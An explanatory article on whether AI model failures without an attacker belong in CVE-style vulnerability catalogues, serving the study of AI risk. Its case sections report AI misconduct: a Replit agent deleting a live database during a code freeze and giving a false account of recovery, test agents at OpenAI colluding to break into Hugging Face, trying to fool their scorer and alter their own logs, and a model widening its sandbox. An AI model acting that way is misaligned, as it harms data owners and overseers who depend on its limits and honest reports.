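# Should AI model failures without an adversary be listed as security vulnerabilities?

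## How software vulnerabilities are named, reported and fixed

Governments, software makers and security researchers keep public catalogues of known security problems so that anyone who runs a faulty program can learn of the fault and fix it. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which began in 1999. These catalogues developed around weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. AI models have such weaknesses too, but they also fail when nobody is attacking them, and people disagree about whether those failures belong in the same catalogues.

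Suppose a company puts a chatbot on its website. An attacker sends it a message with hidden instructions, and the chatbot replies with another customer's records. Then an ordinary customer asks about refunds, and the chatbot describes a refund rule that does not exist. The customer relies on it and loses money. The company needs to hear about both failures, but only the leak involved an attacker and looks like the problems that the software industry has a settled routine for, in which they are reported privately, given a public number and fixed. Whether the invented refund rule should go through that routine depends a good deal on what the routine involves.

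### What a catalogue entry does

CVE was created because security tools had no common names for vulnerabilities. In *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, Mann and Christey (1999) described trying to combine several vendors' tools at MITRE, a non-profit that gives technical support to the US government. Through one hole, known since 1991, outsiders could get into NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, by guessing file identifiers. One vendor labelled it "nfs-guess", another listed it as a "file handle guessing check", and a public advisory covered it along with other holes under a title about SunOS patches. Somebody had to read all the descriptions to work out that they concerned the same hole.

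Vulnerabilities were also hard to count. One scanner ran 13 tests for NFS problems, all of which pointed to the same 6 advisories, while searches of two other databases returned 20 and 4 results. Mann and Christey could not tell how many NFS vulnerabilities there were, or therefore how complete any of the tools was. According to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000), one early CVE entry had reportedly gone by 10 names in different vendors' databases, and administrators who could not be sure which problem was meant could not apply a fix.

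Mann and Christey proposed a plain list of names with no classification. They compared computer security to chemistry before the periodic table. Lavoisier and his collaborators listed 33 elements in 1787, and more than 80 years passed before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a system. Strictly speaking, CVE is an enumeration and not a taxonomy, but it still involves some classification because somebody has to decide what may go on the list.

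The CVE list opened with 321 entries and now holds more than 300,000 (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*). MITRE runs it under contract to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Jerry Gamblin, a researcher who tracks the figures, counted 48,185 new records in 2025. The total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, writes that AI-assisted research is driving the rise, which comes soon after the programme nearly lost its government funding in 2025. CISA responded to the volume in September 2026 with a plan to make the records more accurate and the programme sturdier.

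A CVE entry can also create a duty to fix the vulnerability. CISA keeps a separate, much shorter list, Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), of CVE entries that attackers are known to have used. It held 1,754 entries in October 2026. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, US federal civilian agencies must prioritize repairs according to how exposed the machine is, whether the vulnerability is on the KEV list, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much they would gain from a successful attack. The shortest deadline is three days, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026). The directive doesn't bind private firms, but CISA recommends that they take the same approach.

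### One bug from discovery to repair

Rsync is a program that copies files between computers and keeps the copies in sync. Many backup products build on it, and public download sites use it to distribute files. In January 2025, its users learned of six vulnerabilities in it. The worst, CVE-2024-12084, shows how vulnerabilities are usually named, reported and fixed.

This process is called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a problem reports it privately to those who can fix it, and the parties publish at an agreed time. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between in such cases since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that the secrecy is needed because knowledge of a vulnerability helps attackers most when the people running the software have no remedy yet. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into six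 phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

Three researchers at Google discovered the rsync bug. Rsync compares checksums, short strings computed from a file's contents, to find which parts of the file differ between two computers. The server program set aside 16 bytes for a checksum, but some newer kinds are longer, and the program did not properly check the length that the other computer supplied. An attacker could therefore write data past the end of the reserved space, into memory that the program needed for other purposes. This is called a heap buffer overflow. A second bug leaked the contents of the server's memory one byte at a time. CERT/CC's *Rsync contains six vulnerabilities* (2025) warns that the two bugs together let an attacker run any code on the server using only anonymous read access, which public download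 sites offer to everyone.

Finders often report bugs themselves, but here the finders and the reporter were different people. CERT/CC credits the report of all six bugs to Andrew Tridgell, one of rsync's original authors. A coordinator is useful in a case like this because so many other organisations ship rsync inside their own products that no one person could be expected to know them all. On 25 November 2024 CERT/CC notified dozens of them, from small Linux projects to Apple and Microsoft.

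Each recipient then had to triage the report, deciding whether it was valid, how serious it was and who must act. AlmaLinux, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, found the overflow in one of its three current releases. The network equipment maker F5 found no impact on its products. FreeBSD replied that its base system does not include rsync and that administrators who choose to install it must judge the risk themselves. Although the disclosure was well run, many vendors, including Apple and Microsoft, never gave a public answer, and CERT/CC still listed their status as "unknown" when it revised the page in August 2025.

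The rsync bug also needed a CVE ID. More than 530 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), may issue these IDs, each within a stated scope. Most are software vendors that assign IDs to faults in their own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the CNA whose scope fits best gets the first chance to assign an ID. If the vendor is not a CNA, MITRE prefers the vendor to ask it for an ID, but accepts a request from the discoverer if the vendor refuses or does not respond. For rsync the CNA was Red Hat, another maker of Linux systems. Red Hat's main product never contained the bug because, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-12084*, the company had not shipped either of the two affected rsync versions. CNAs often reserve an ID weeks before publication, so this one carries the year 2024 although the public heard of the bug in 2025.

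Tait (2025), in *RSYNC*, then gave this vulnerability a severity score of 9.8 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score is high partly because an attacker could reach the vulnerability over a network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by a victim. The rest of the score depends on harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or programs without permission. Availability means that the system works when its users need it.

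Some of the rsync bugs threatened only one of these properties. The memory leak threatened only confidentiality and scored 7.5. Another bug, which let a malicious server write files outside the folder that the user had chosen, threatened only integrity and scored 6.5. The overflow threatened all three, since an attacker who can run any code on a machine can read its files, change them or shut it down. A bug that only let an attacker crash the server would threaten availability alone, but none of the six was of this kind. How urgently a bug needs fixing also depends on how an organisation uses the software. Red Hat regards the overflow as critical only where a server admits anonymous readers, so the same bug can be an emergency for one organisation and routine maintenance for another.

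The developers of rsync wrote the fix and included it in version 3.4.0. For users who could not update at once, Red Hat suggested workarounds, such as using a firewall to block connections from strangers. Projects differ in how much of this work they do in private. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, fix severe vulnerabilities in a private copy of the code that only the reporter and the security team can see, and fix minor ones through the ordinary public process.

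On 14 January 2025, 50 days after CERT/CC sent its first notices, Nick Tait of Red Hat posted the details to a public mailing list on open-source security. CERT/CC published its own note the same day, and the CVE record appeared a day later. Other bodies can add to a CVE record after publication. The copy in CIRCL's *CVE-2024-12084 (GCVE-0-2024-12084)* (2025) includes a late-February assessment by CISA, which noted that a working demonstration of the attack existed and that attackers could automate it.

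At that point a server was safer only if its owner had installed the new version. NIST, the US standards institute that adds scores and other data to CVE records, points out that neither MITRE nor the CNAs help anyone to patch. CERT/CC urged users to update as soon as possible and to check other software that might contain a copy of rsync. The makers of SmartOS, an operating system that contains one, included a fixed version in their 23 January release. It is much harder to know how many owners of ordinary servers updated, and when.

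### Five kinds of catalogue

Each CVE entry records one fault in particular products, such as the rsync overflow. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of error that lead to such faults, so its entry 122, heap-based buffer overflow, covers the rsync bug and all others of the same type. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a survey by Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), covers the other three kinds of catalogue. MITRE ATLAS describes the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, such as tampering with a model so that it learns the wrong thing. OWASP, a non-profit devoted to software security, publishes lists of risks that developers should guard against, the most familiar being its Top 10 lists. The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, including the death of a pedestrian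 struck by an autonomous car and a wrongful arrest to which facial recognition contributed.

Whether it makes sense to "list" a model failure may depend on whether the catalogue records instances, types of error, attackers' techniques or events. A server's owner can patch an instance, but nobody can patch a type of error or a technique. Knowing about those still helps people build better products. An event is over by the time anyone records it.

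### Vulnerability, flaw, hazard and incident

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a security policy, whether or not anyone wrote that policy down. A security policy sets out who may do what with a system. For example, all owners of an rsync server would expect strangers not to run programs on it, though few will have written that rule down. Mann and Christey warned in 1999 that any definition broad enough to cover both programming faults and badly configured networks would be ambiguous about what counts.

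*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form for AI systems, defines three more terms used by people who study AI failures: "incident", "hazard" and "vulnerability". An incident is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. For example, an unrepaired rsync server is a hazard, and the theft of passwords through it is an incident. The paper defines "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard" and distinguishes the two only by who commonly uses them, with safety engineers saying "hazard" and security professionals saying "vulnerability".

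Their broadest term is "flaw", which covers problems with or without malicious intent, whether or not they have caused harm so far. The definition is very close to the second half of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, since it also describes conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of some explicit or implicit policy. For a vulnerability it must be a security policy, while for a flaw it can be a policy about safety, security or any other undesirable effect of using the system.

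## What it means for a model to fail without an adversary

The definition of a flaw leaves intent open, and intent is only one of the things people have in mind when they call a failure non-adversarial. They may mean any of the following:

- Nobody intends harm.
- Nobody outside the system supplies hostile input.
- Nothing inside the system, the model included, works against its operator.

When an ordinary customer asks an ordinary question and gets a false answer, all three are probably true. In other cases, only some of them are. If a disgruntled engineer trains a model to leak data after a certain date, no hostile input arrives from outside, but the engineer intends harm. A security tester might hide a harmless instruction in a web page to see whether a chatbot will follow it. This is the same technique as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input to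 redirect its behaviour, but the tester means no harm.

The hardest of these questions to settle is whether something inside the system works against its operator, because people dispute whether a model can itself be an adversary. In ordinary usage, an adversary is a person or group who deliberately tries to make a system violate its security policy. California's SB 53 nonetheless covers something close to an adversarial model. The law, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain critical safety incidents. One kind is a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Such behaviour counts even if no harm has followed and no person wanted it to happen, unless an evaluation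 was designed to elicit it.

Sidhu and colleagues also describe a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository for classifying causes. It records separately which entity was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened. Someone using the scheme can therefore enter both "AI" and "intentional" without deciding whether an AI system counts as an attacker.

The most workable way to classify failures is probably by what people intended. Under this test, a non-adversarial failure is harmful or unintended model behaviour that no person set out to cause. Investigators can often find out what the people involved were trying to do, but there is still no agreement on what would count as a model trying to do harm.

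### The CrowdStrike outage

Software failed without an adversary long before chatbots, and one recent failure was about as large as any cyberattack. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty configuration update to its Falcon software on Windows computers. The update made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list of 20, so it read memory past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could not start properly, and people had to repair them one at a time.

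CrowdStrike's chief executive said that the outage was neither a security incident nor a cyberattack. CISA agreed that no malicious activity had caused it, though it warned that criminals were using the confusion to send fraudulent messages. CrowdStrike also rejected later claims that an attacker could have used the bug to run code. But availability is one of the three properties that security is supposed to protect, and millions of users lost it. The bug also resembled the rsync overflow, since both programs went past the end of a reserved piece of memory.

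The disagreement is mostly about whether "security" refers to a set of properties or to defense against an adversary. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of AI agent failures uses the first meaning. It defines security failures as those that cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, and mentions a threat actor only as an example. Read literally, this definition would include an AI agent's crash caused by an honest mistake. Microsoft separately defines safety failures as those that affect the responsible use of AI, often by harming users or society.

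The outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike was a security failure on the properties view and an accident on the contest view. The contest view does explain why CrowdStrike, unlike the coordinators of the rsync disclosure, had no reason to keep the fault quiet while it prepared a remedy. No attacker was waiting to learn of it, and customers needed the news at once. But they also needed a workaround, a corrected file and a clear account of which machines were affected, just as they would have after an attack.

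### Malice as one property of a fault

Reliability engineers had a way of handling such cases twenty years earlier. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in 2004, put accidents and attacks into a single classification. Research on dependability and research on security had been converging. Dependability researchers, who studied the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust, had realised that studying only nonmalicious faults left out part of the problem. Security researchers had concentrated on confidentiality and needed to give more attention to integrity and availability, which belong to both fields.

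Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error in a system's state, which may in turn lead to a failure that users notice. They classify faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether the fault arose in development or in use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether a person meant to cause harm. Of the 256 theoretical combinations, they identify 31 as likely, and only 6 of those involve malice.

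They define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. Either fault may be malicious or not. One of their examples is a computer without proper shielding, which external interference can disrupt much as an intruder can exploit a programming error. Another is an unchecked buffer, which they class as a nonmalicious and nondeliberate development fault. The worst rsync bug was a fault of this kind. Nobody wrote it to let strangers in, and malice would have been involved only when somebody exploited it. The CrowdStrike outage fits the same pattern, except that both faults were honest mistakes. The software had a fault in how it read its list, and a bad update triggered it.

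This is a good argument against asking first whether each failure had an attacker, but a weaker one for putting every failure on one public list. The 2004 taxonomy helps engineers specify which faults a system must withstand. Vendors now use CVE entries to decide which reports to answer first, and government agencies use them to decide which repairs to make within three days. The taxonomy does not help with either decision.

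The scheme is also somewhat awkward to apply to AI models. Avižienis and colleagues allow that intruders may be "humans and other systems", such as malicious software, but they define a malicious fault by the aims of developers or of people who interact with the system. A virus counts as malicious because its author meant harm. If a model has a harmful tendency that nobody chose to give it, the nearest class is an accidental development fault, even if the resulting behaviour looks purposeful. The paper briefly mentions that unexpected challenges might come from "emergent properties" like those of HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it has no separate class for them.

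### Errors and attacks in the EU's AI Act

European legislators made a distinction that the 2004 taxonomy had softened. The European Commission's *Article 15* applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit and medicine. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that occur within them or their surroundings, particularly when they interact with people or other systems. It suggests redundancy, such as backups and fail-safe plans.

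Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. Its examples include data poisoning (tampering with training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err).

The boundary between paragraphs 4 and 5 is not entirely clear. The list of attacks in paragraph 5 ends with "model flaws", which are not attacks. The drafters may have meant flaws that an attacker could use, which seems the more natural reading because the rest of the paragraph is about hostile outsiders. But someone could also read the phrase as requiring security measures for model flaws in general. Paragraph 5 also leaves a gap, since a dishonest employee with valid access is hardly an unauthorised third party, and neither is the model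 itself. A model that acted against its operator would fit more easily under paragraph 4, as a fault within the system.

Separating failures caused by an adversary from other failures helps explain why some remedies differ, since filtering hostile inputs will not help when a model errs on friendly ones. Other remedies work for both kinds, such as a backup that restores a deleted database whether a thief, a clumsy employee or an AI agent deleted it.

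### The airline chatbot

A small claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a real case similar to the invented refund rule. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website the same day to book a flight. Its chatbot replied that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page on the website, but that page ruled this out. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the refund within days, but Air Canada refused it.

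Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

There was no adversary in this case in any of the three senses. It is less certain that the error was a hallucination, which is fluent model output that is false or refers to things that do not exist. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place some weeks before the release of ChatGPT. The chatbot may have been an older system that gave prepared answers, in which case someone had written a wrong one. The customer's loss would have been the same, but the error would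 have been much easier to fix. In February 2023, Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

### The deleted database

In July 2025 an AI coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. This was false, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

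No person wanted the data gone, and no outsider had sent the agent anything hostile. It is harder to say whether the agent worked against its operator. It disobeyed an instruction and then gave false information that could have stopped the owner from undoing the damage, which would look suspicious in a human employee. Lemkin allowed that the agent might have made up its answer or been unaware of the recovery options. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent as replying that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but this is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible excuse whether or not the excuse describes what happened inside it.

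This failure looks much more like a security problem than the airline chatbot's did. Data that should have stayed intact disappeared, and the owner could not use the database until he had restored it. A vandal with the agent's access could have done the same damage. Replit's remedies would also be familiar to a security engineer. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch running code. These changes limit the damage an agent can do when it ignores an instruction, but don't make it less likely to ignore one.

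### The invented package names

Programmers usually download some of their code as ready-made packages, which they install by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can find out which nonexistent names models tend to produce, register one, and publish malicious code under it. The next programmer who follows the model's recommendation installs the malicious code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

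*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports the newest measurements, from about 40,000 programming questions put to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named in the answers did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. Spracklen and colleagues, whose questions Churilov reused, found in 2024 that the average share of invented package names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. That gap has closed, at least for the one open model in the newer test, but the best models of 2024 already had rates of about 3.6%.

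These rates depend on how errors are counted. Churilov's earlier figures were about a fifth too high, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another inside a program. After the correction, there were 104 names that all five models invented. If the registry allowed an attacker to register one of those names, the attacker could reach the users of several AI companies at once.

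So far attackers have registered few of the invented names. About 1% were registered by anyone within six months, and the rate was the same for names Churilov had accidentally made public as for names that had stayed private. Still, at least 23 of the package names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, found that half of the wrong names they produced already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages. The two results are not directly comparable, because Churilov counted only names that didn't exist when the model wrote them. But the second result shows that a tool that only checks whether a package exists would miss many bad recommendations.

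When a model invents a name that nobody has registered, no adversary is involved. If a criminal registers the name a week later, the same output becomes the first step of an attack, although the model has not changed. Under the 2004 taxonomy, the model's tendency to invent names is a nonmalicious internal fault, and the registration is a malicious external fault.

Some cases fall between failures with an adversary and failures without one. The security company Aikido describes an experiment in which a researcher named Lanyado registered the invented package name "huggingface-cli", as an attacker would, but with a harmless package. The package received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the install command into one of its public code repositories. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found AI agents trying to run a package called "react-codeshift",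 apparently a blend of two real names. According to Aikido, nobody had planted the name, and Eriksen claimed it himself.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents exercises in an environment that was supposed to be closed, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. Some of the exercises were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The Record reported that Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no sign of tampering with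 its public models.

The agents appear to have been trying to pass a test. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the exercises. METR, an independent evaluator that later read the agents' written reasoning, concluded that their main goal was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find the answers. METR based this conclusion on about 1,300 very long transcripts and warns that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

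OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed", so the break-in was non-adversarial if an adversary requires human intent. The lack of human intent also complicates the break-in's legal status. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, pointed out that hacking is an offence only if done knowingly, and that the law is still unclear when an AI system does it.

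Whether hostile input came from outside the system depends on where the system ends. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated over doing unauthorised harm to a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. That message was hostile input from outside if the system is a single agent, but it came from within if the system is the whole group of agents. Avižienis and colleagues warned in 2004 that uncertainty about system boundaries makes even basic definitions difficult, and the boundaries are even less certain when a thousand agents pass messages to each other.

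The evidence shows that the agents overrode their operator's limits to get a good score, but people who agree on that may still disagree about whether to call them adversaries. Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions. However, Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The tampering was mostly meant to fool the scorer.

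The vulnerabilities that the agents used are a separate matter from the agents' disposition to use them. One of the vulnerabilities was in a product made by the software company JFrog, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes a fairly ordinary coordinated disclosure, after which JFrog fixed the product for all customers and told those who run their own copies to upgrade. Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* counts nine previously unknown vulnerabilities that JFrog credited to OpenAI's models and has since patched. JFrog is a CVE Numbering Authority. A human intruder could have used the same vulnerabilities, and the CVE entries would have looked much the same.

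Closing individual holes did not remove the agents' tendency to look for ways out. OpenAI blocked one route and rebuilt the affected service in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, but within days the agents had found others. The company suspects that training was partly responsible, because it had rewarded some earlier attempts to cheat. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is impossible.

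The disposition was also less uniform than a software hole, which exists in every copy of the same version. Some agents saw what the others were doing and declined to take part. In tests after the incident, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran its agents with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious cases of this kind and how training and deployment produced them. JFrog could repair its own product without knowing any of that, but it could not change the agents' readiness to look for other holes.

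## Whether such failures meet the CVE definition of a vulnerability

JFrog's bugs clearly belonged on the CVE list. Whether the agents' readiness to look for bugs could also have been listed depends on the rules for CNAs, which the CVE Program last revised in August 2026. These rules set out what counts as a vulnerability and when a CNA should give it an ID. Some clauses are mandatory, but most of those relevant to AI models are recommendations, and the programme expects CNAs to use judgment in difficult cases.

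### Whether a vulnerability needs an attacker

The CVE programme's definition has one part about exploitation and another about security policy, separated only by a semicolon. The part about exploitation implies an attacker, because people normally exploit things on purpose. But the attacker only has to be possible, since the rsync overflow was a vulnerability before anybody exploited it.

The part about policy does not mention exploitation. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt et al., 2020) takes the same words from CERT/CC, which listed software defects, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment as possible causes. Any of these can result from honest mistakes.

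The semicolon in the CVE definition could mean "and" or "or". "Or" is more plausible, because anything that meets the part about exploitation also violates some security policy, so requiring both would make the part about policy redundant. On that reading, a failure with no adversary can be a vulnerability, as long as the policy it violates is about security.

That condition is hard to apply because the rules do not define "security policy". The term could cover only who may read, change or use something, or it could include any expectation about how a system should behave. On the broader reading, a vulnerability would be the same as what Longpre and colleagues call a flaw. The programme describes its subject as "technical, cybersecurity Vulnerabilities", which favours the narrower reading.

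### Impact, separate fixes and changed circumstances

Under rule 4.1.2, CNAs should not count conditions or behaviours as vulnerabilities if they have no security impact. The rule's examples of security impact are more access for an attacker, less availability of a target, and any other violation of security policy. Only the first requires an attacker. The CrowdStrike update made millions of computers unavailable, so it would fit the second if "target" simply means the affected machine. The rule does exclude failures that harm people without affecting security. For example, when a chatbot flatters someone into a bad decision, nobody gains access to anything or loses the use of a system.

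Under rule 4.1.9 (4.1.10 in the 2024 version), CNAs are to consider whether problems are "independently fixable". The rule is for counting vulnerabilities and doesn't require that each one have a fix. Two bugs are separate vulnerabilities if a developer could fix either one alone, and rule 4.2.7 recommends an ID whether or not a fix exists. Counting is hard with AI models. If a model invents a thousand package names, it may have a thousand faults or only one, since retraining might change all the names together. A CNA that can't tell should assign a single ID.

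A product can also become vulnerable without changing. Rule 4.1.13 allows CNAs to recognise new vulnerabilities, or new types of vulnerability, when the world around a product changes. Its examples include the growth in computing power that made old cryptographic algorithms insecure and the change in attitudes towards protocols that send data unencrypted. Spring and colleagues make the same point about buildings, which were not vulnerable to aeroplanes until aeroplanes existed. Models' tendency to invent package names became a security matter in much the same way, once programmers were installing packages that models recommended and strangers could register the invented names.

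Under Rule 4.2.3, CNAs must not use the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an ID, and the rule mentions artificial intelligence by name. The programme's podcast, We Speak CVE, presented this neutrality as one of the main topics of the 2024 rules. A CNA therefore cannot reject a report, or assign an ID, only because the product is an AI model. It can still refuse an ID if the failure has no security impact.

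If a CNA has made a good-faith effort and still cannot decide, rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning the ID so that people can identify and discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. This default matters because the definition is so open. It favours listing doubtful cases, but it does not cover failures that clearly fall outside security.

### NVIDIA's argument against CVE IDs for models

The best-developed case for keeping models off the list is NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. The chipmaker argues that CVE IDs should go to the software that loads and runs a model, and almost never to the model. Its argument rests on three premises:

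- A model that produces a bad output is still behaving as trained.
- The defect that lets the output do damage lies in the surrounding application.
- A CVE record is worth having only if it helps users find and fix a problem in one particular product.

NVIDIA was considering attacks, such as extracting training data or bypassing a model's restrictions with a clever prompt, but its premises would also exclude most non-adversarial failures. It also paraphrases the CVE definition as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This omits the part about security policy, which best supports counting failures without an attacker as vulnerabilities.

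**Behaving as trained.** A model's failure can be a defect even though, in one sense, its training produced every output. The rsync server was also behaving as programmed when it wrote past the end of its reserved memory, and people still called that a defect because the developers didn't want it. Similarly, nobody intended Replit's agent to delete a live database. NVIDIA's own test also depends on intention, since it covers a model that fails its "intended inference function" in a way that violates a security property.

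Developers expect a model to make some errors, so a single error does not show that anything is wrong with it. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could itself serve as the security policy, which an attacker would violate by feeding the model inputs that are normally rare. Such a policy could also be violated without an attacker. If a company promised that its coding model would invent fewer than 1% of package names and the true figure was 4%, it would have broken an explicit policy, and arguably a security policy, because attackers can exploit those names. But someone would first have to set the rate, and Spring and colleagues concede that security analysts find it hard to reason about policies stated as probabilities.

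**The defect is in the application.** NVIDIA compares models to databases. In a blind SQL injection attack, an attacker sends crafted queries through an insecure website and extracts the contents of its database one bit at a time. The database answers every query as designed, and the fault is in the website that passed the queries on.

The comparison works well for AI agents, as an existing CVE record shows. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's own computer inside a sandbox, a restricted area meant to limit what it can change. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could accept a folder path generated by the model as the area where the agent was allowed to write, even if the path lay outside the folder where the user had started. The model could in effect move the boundary of its own sandbox, which let the agent write files and run commands wherever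 the Codex program had permission, although a separate block on network access still held. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) attributes this to a bug in the sandbox's configuration logic, which OpenAI fixed in version 0.39.0 by validating the boundary. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) lists a severity of 8.6 out of 10, with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

This record is probably the closest precedent for listing a failure without an adversary. An attacker might have exploited the bug by planting instructions for the model to read, but the description does not mention one, and an ordinary mistake by the model would have been enough to cross the boundary. The record also supports NVIDIA's view of where the defect lies, because it names versions of Codex CLI rather than the model that generated the path, and the fix did not change the model. CVE-2024-3303, which GCVE's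 *CWE-1427* gives as an example of badly constructed prompts, follows the same pattern, though that failure requires an attacker. Prompt injection let an outsider extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for managing code, and the record lists the affected versions of GitLab.

The comparison with databases is weaker when the harm comes from a false answer. A programmer can prevent SQL injection quite reliably by sending data separately from commands, but an application has no similar way to separate a chatbot's true sentences from its false ones, because it would often need to have the correct answer already.

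CNAs can decide such cases using Rule 4.2.14, which covers products that inherit a problem from another product they use. If there is a secure way to use the underlying product, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE ID. Otherwise, a single ID covers the shared problem. NVIDIA's premise therefore holds only where developers have a secure way to use a model. Codex's developers had one, since the program could check the path.

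Apple may also have fixed at least one vulnerability by changing a model. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in Face ID, the face recognition that unlocks Apple's phones. Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". This is only a partial counterexample, because Apple gave no details and the vulnerable product was Face ID as a whole, not just a model.

**A CVE record can cover a problem that many products share or that users cannot fix.** NVIDIA asks whether a problem is unique enough to one model for an ID to help users identify and remedy it, but this test is stricter than the CVE rules. A record must name at least one affected product, yet CVE-2004-2761 concerns MD5, a cryptographic algorithm that many products shared. Rule 4.2.2.2 also recommends an ID when people other than the supplier need to act or assess their risk, and customers can assess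 a risk they cannot remove.

The premise works much better as advice on keeping a catalogue useful. If every model had an entry saying that it sometimes makes things up, nobody would learn anything from them. Churilov's five coding models invented package names at similar rates, so five records would hardly help a programmer choose between them. Other failures vary more. The tendency of OpenAI's agents to attack infrastructure depended heavily on the instructions and software around them, which a customer would certainly want to know. But a record of that tendency would describe a configuration of the model and its software, which is close to what NVIDIA recommends.

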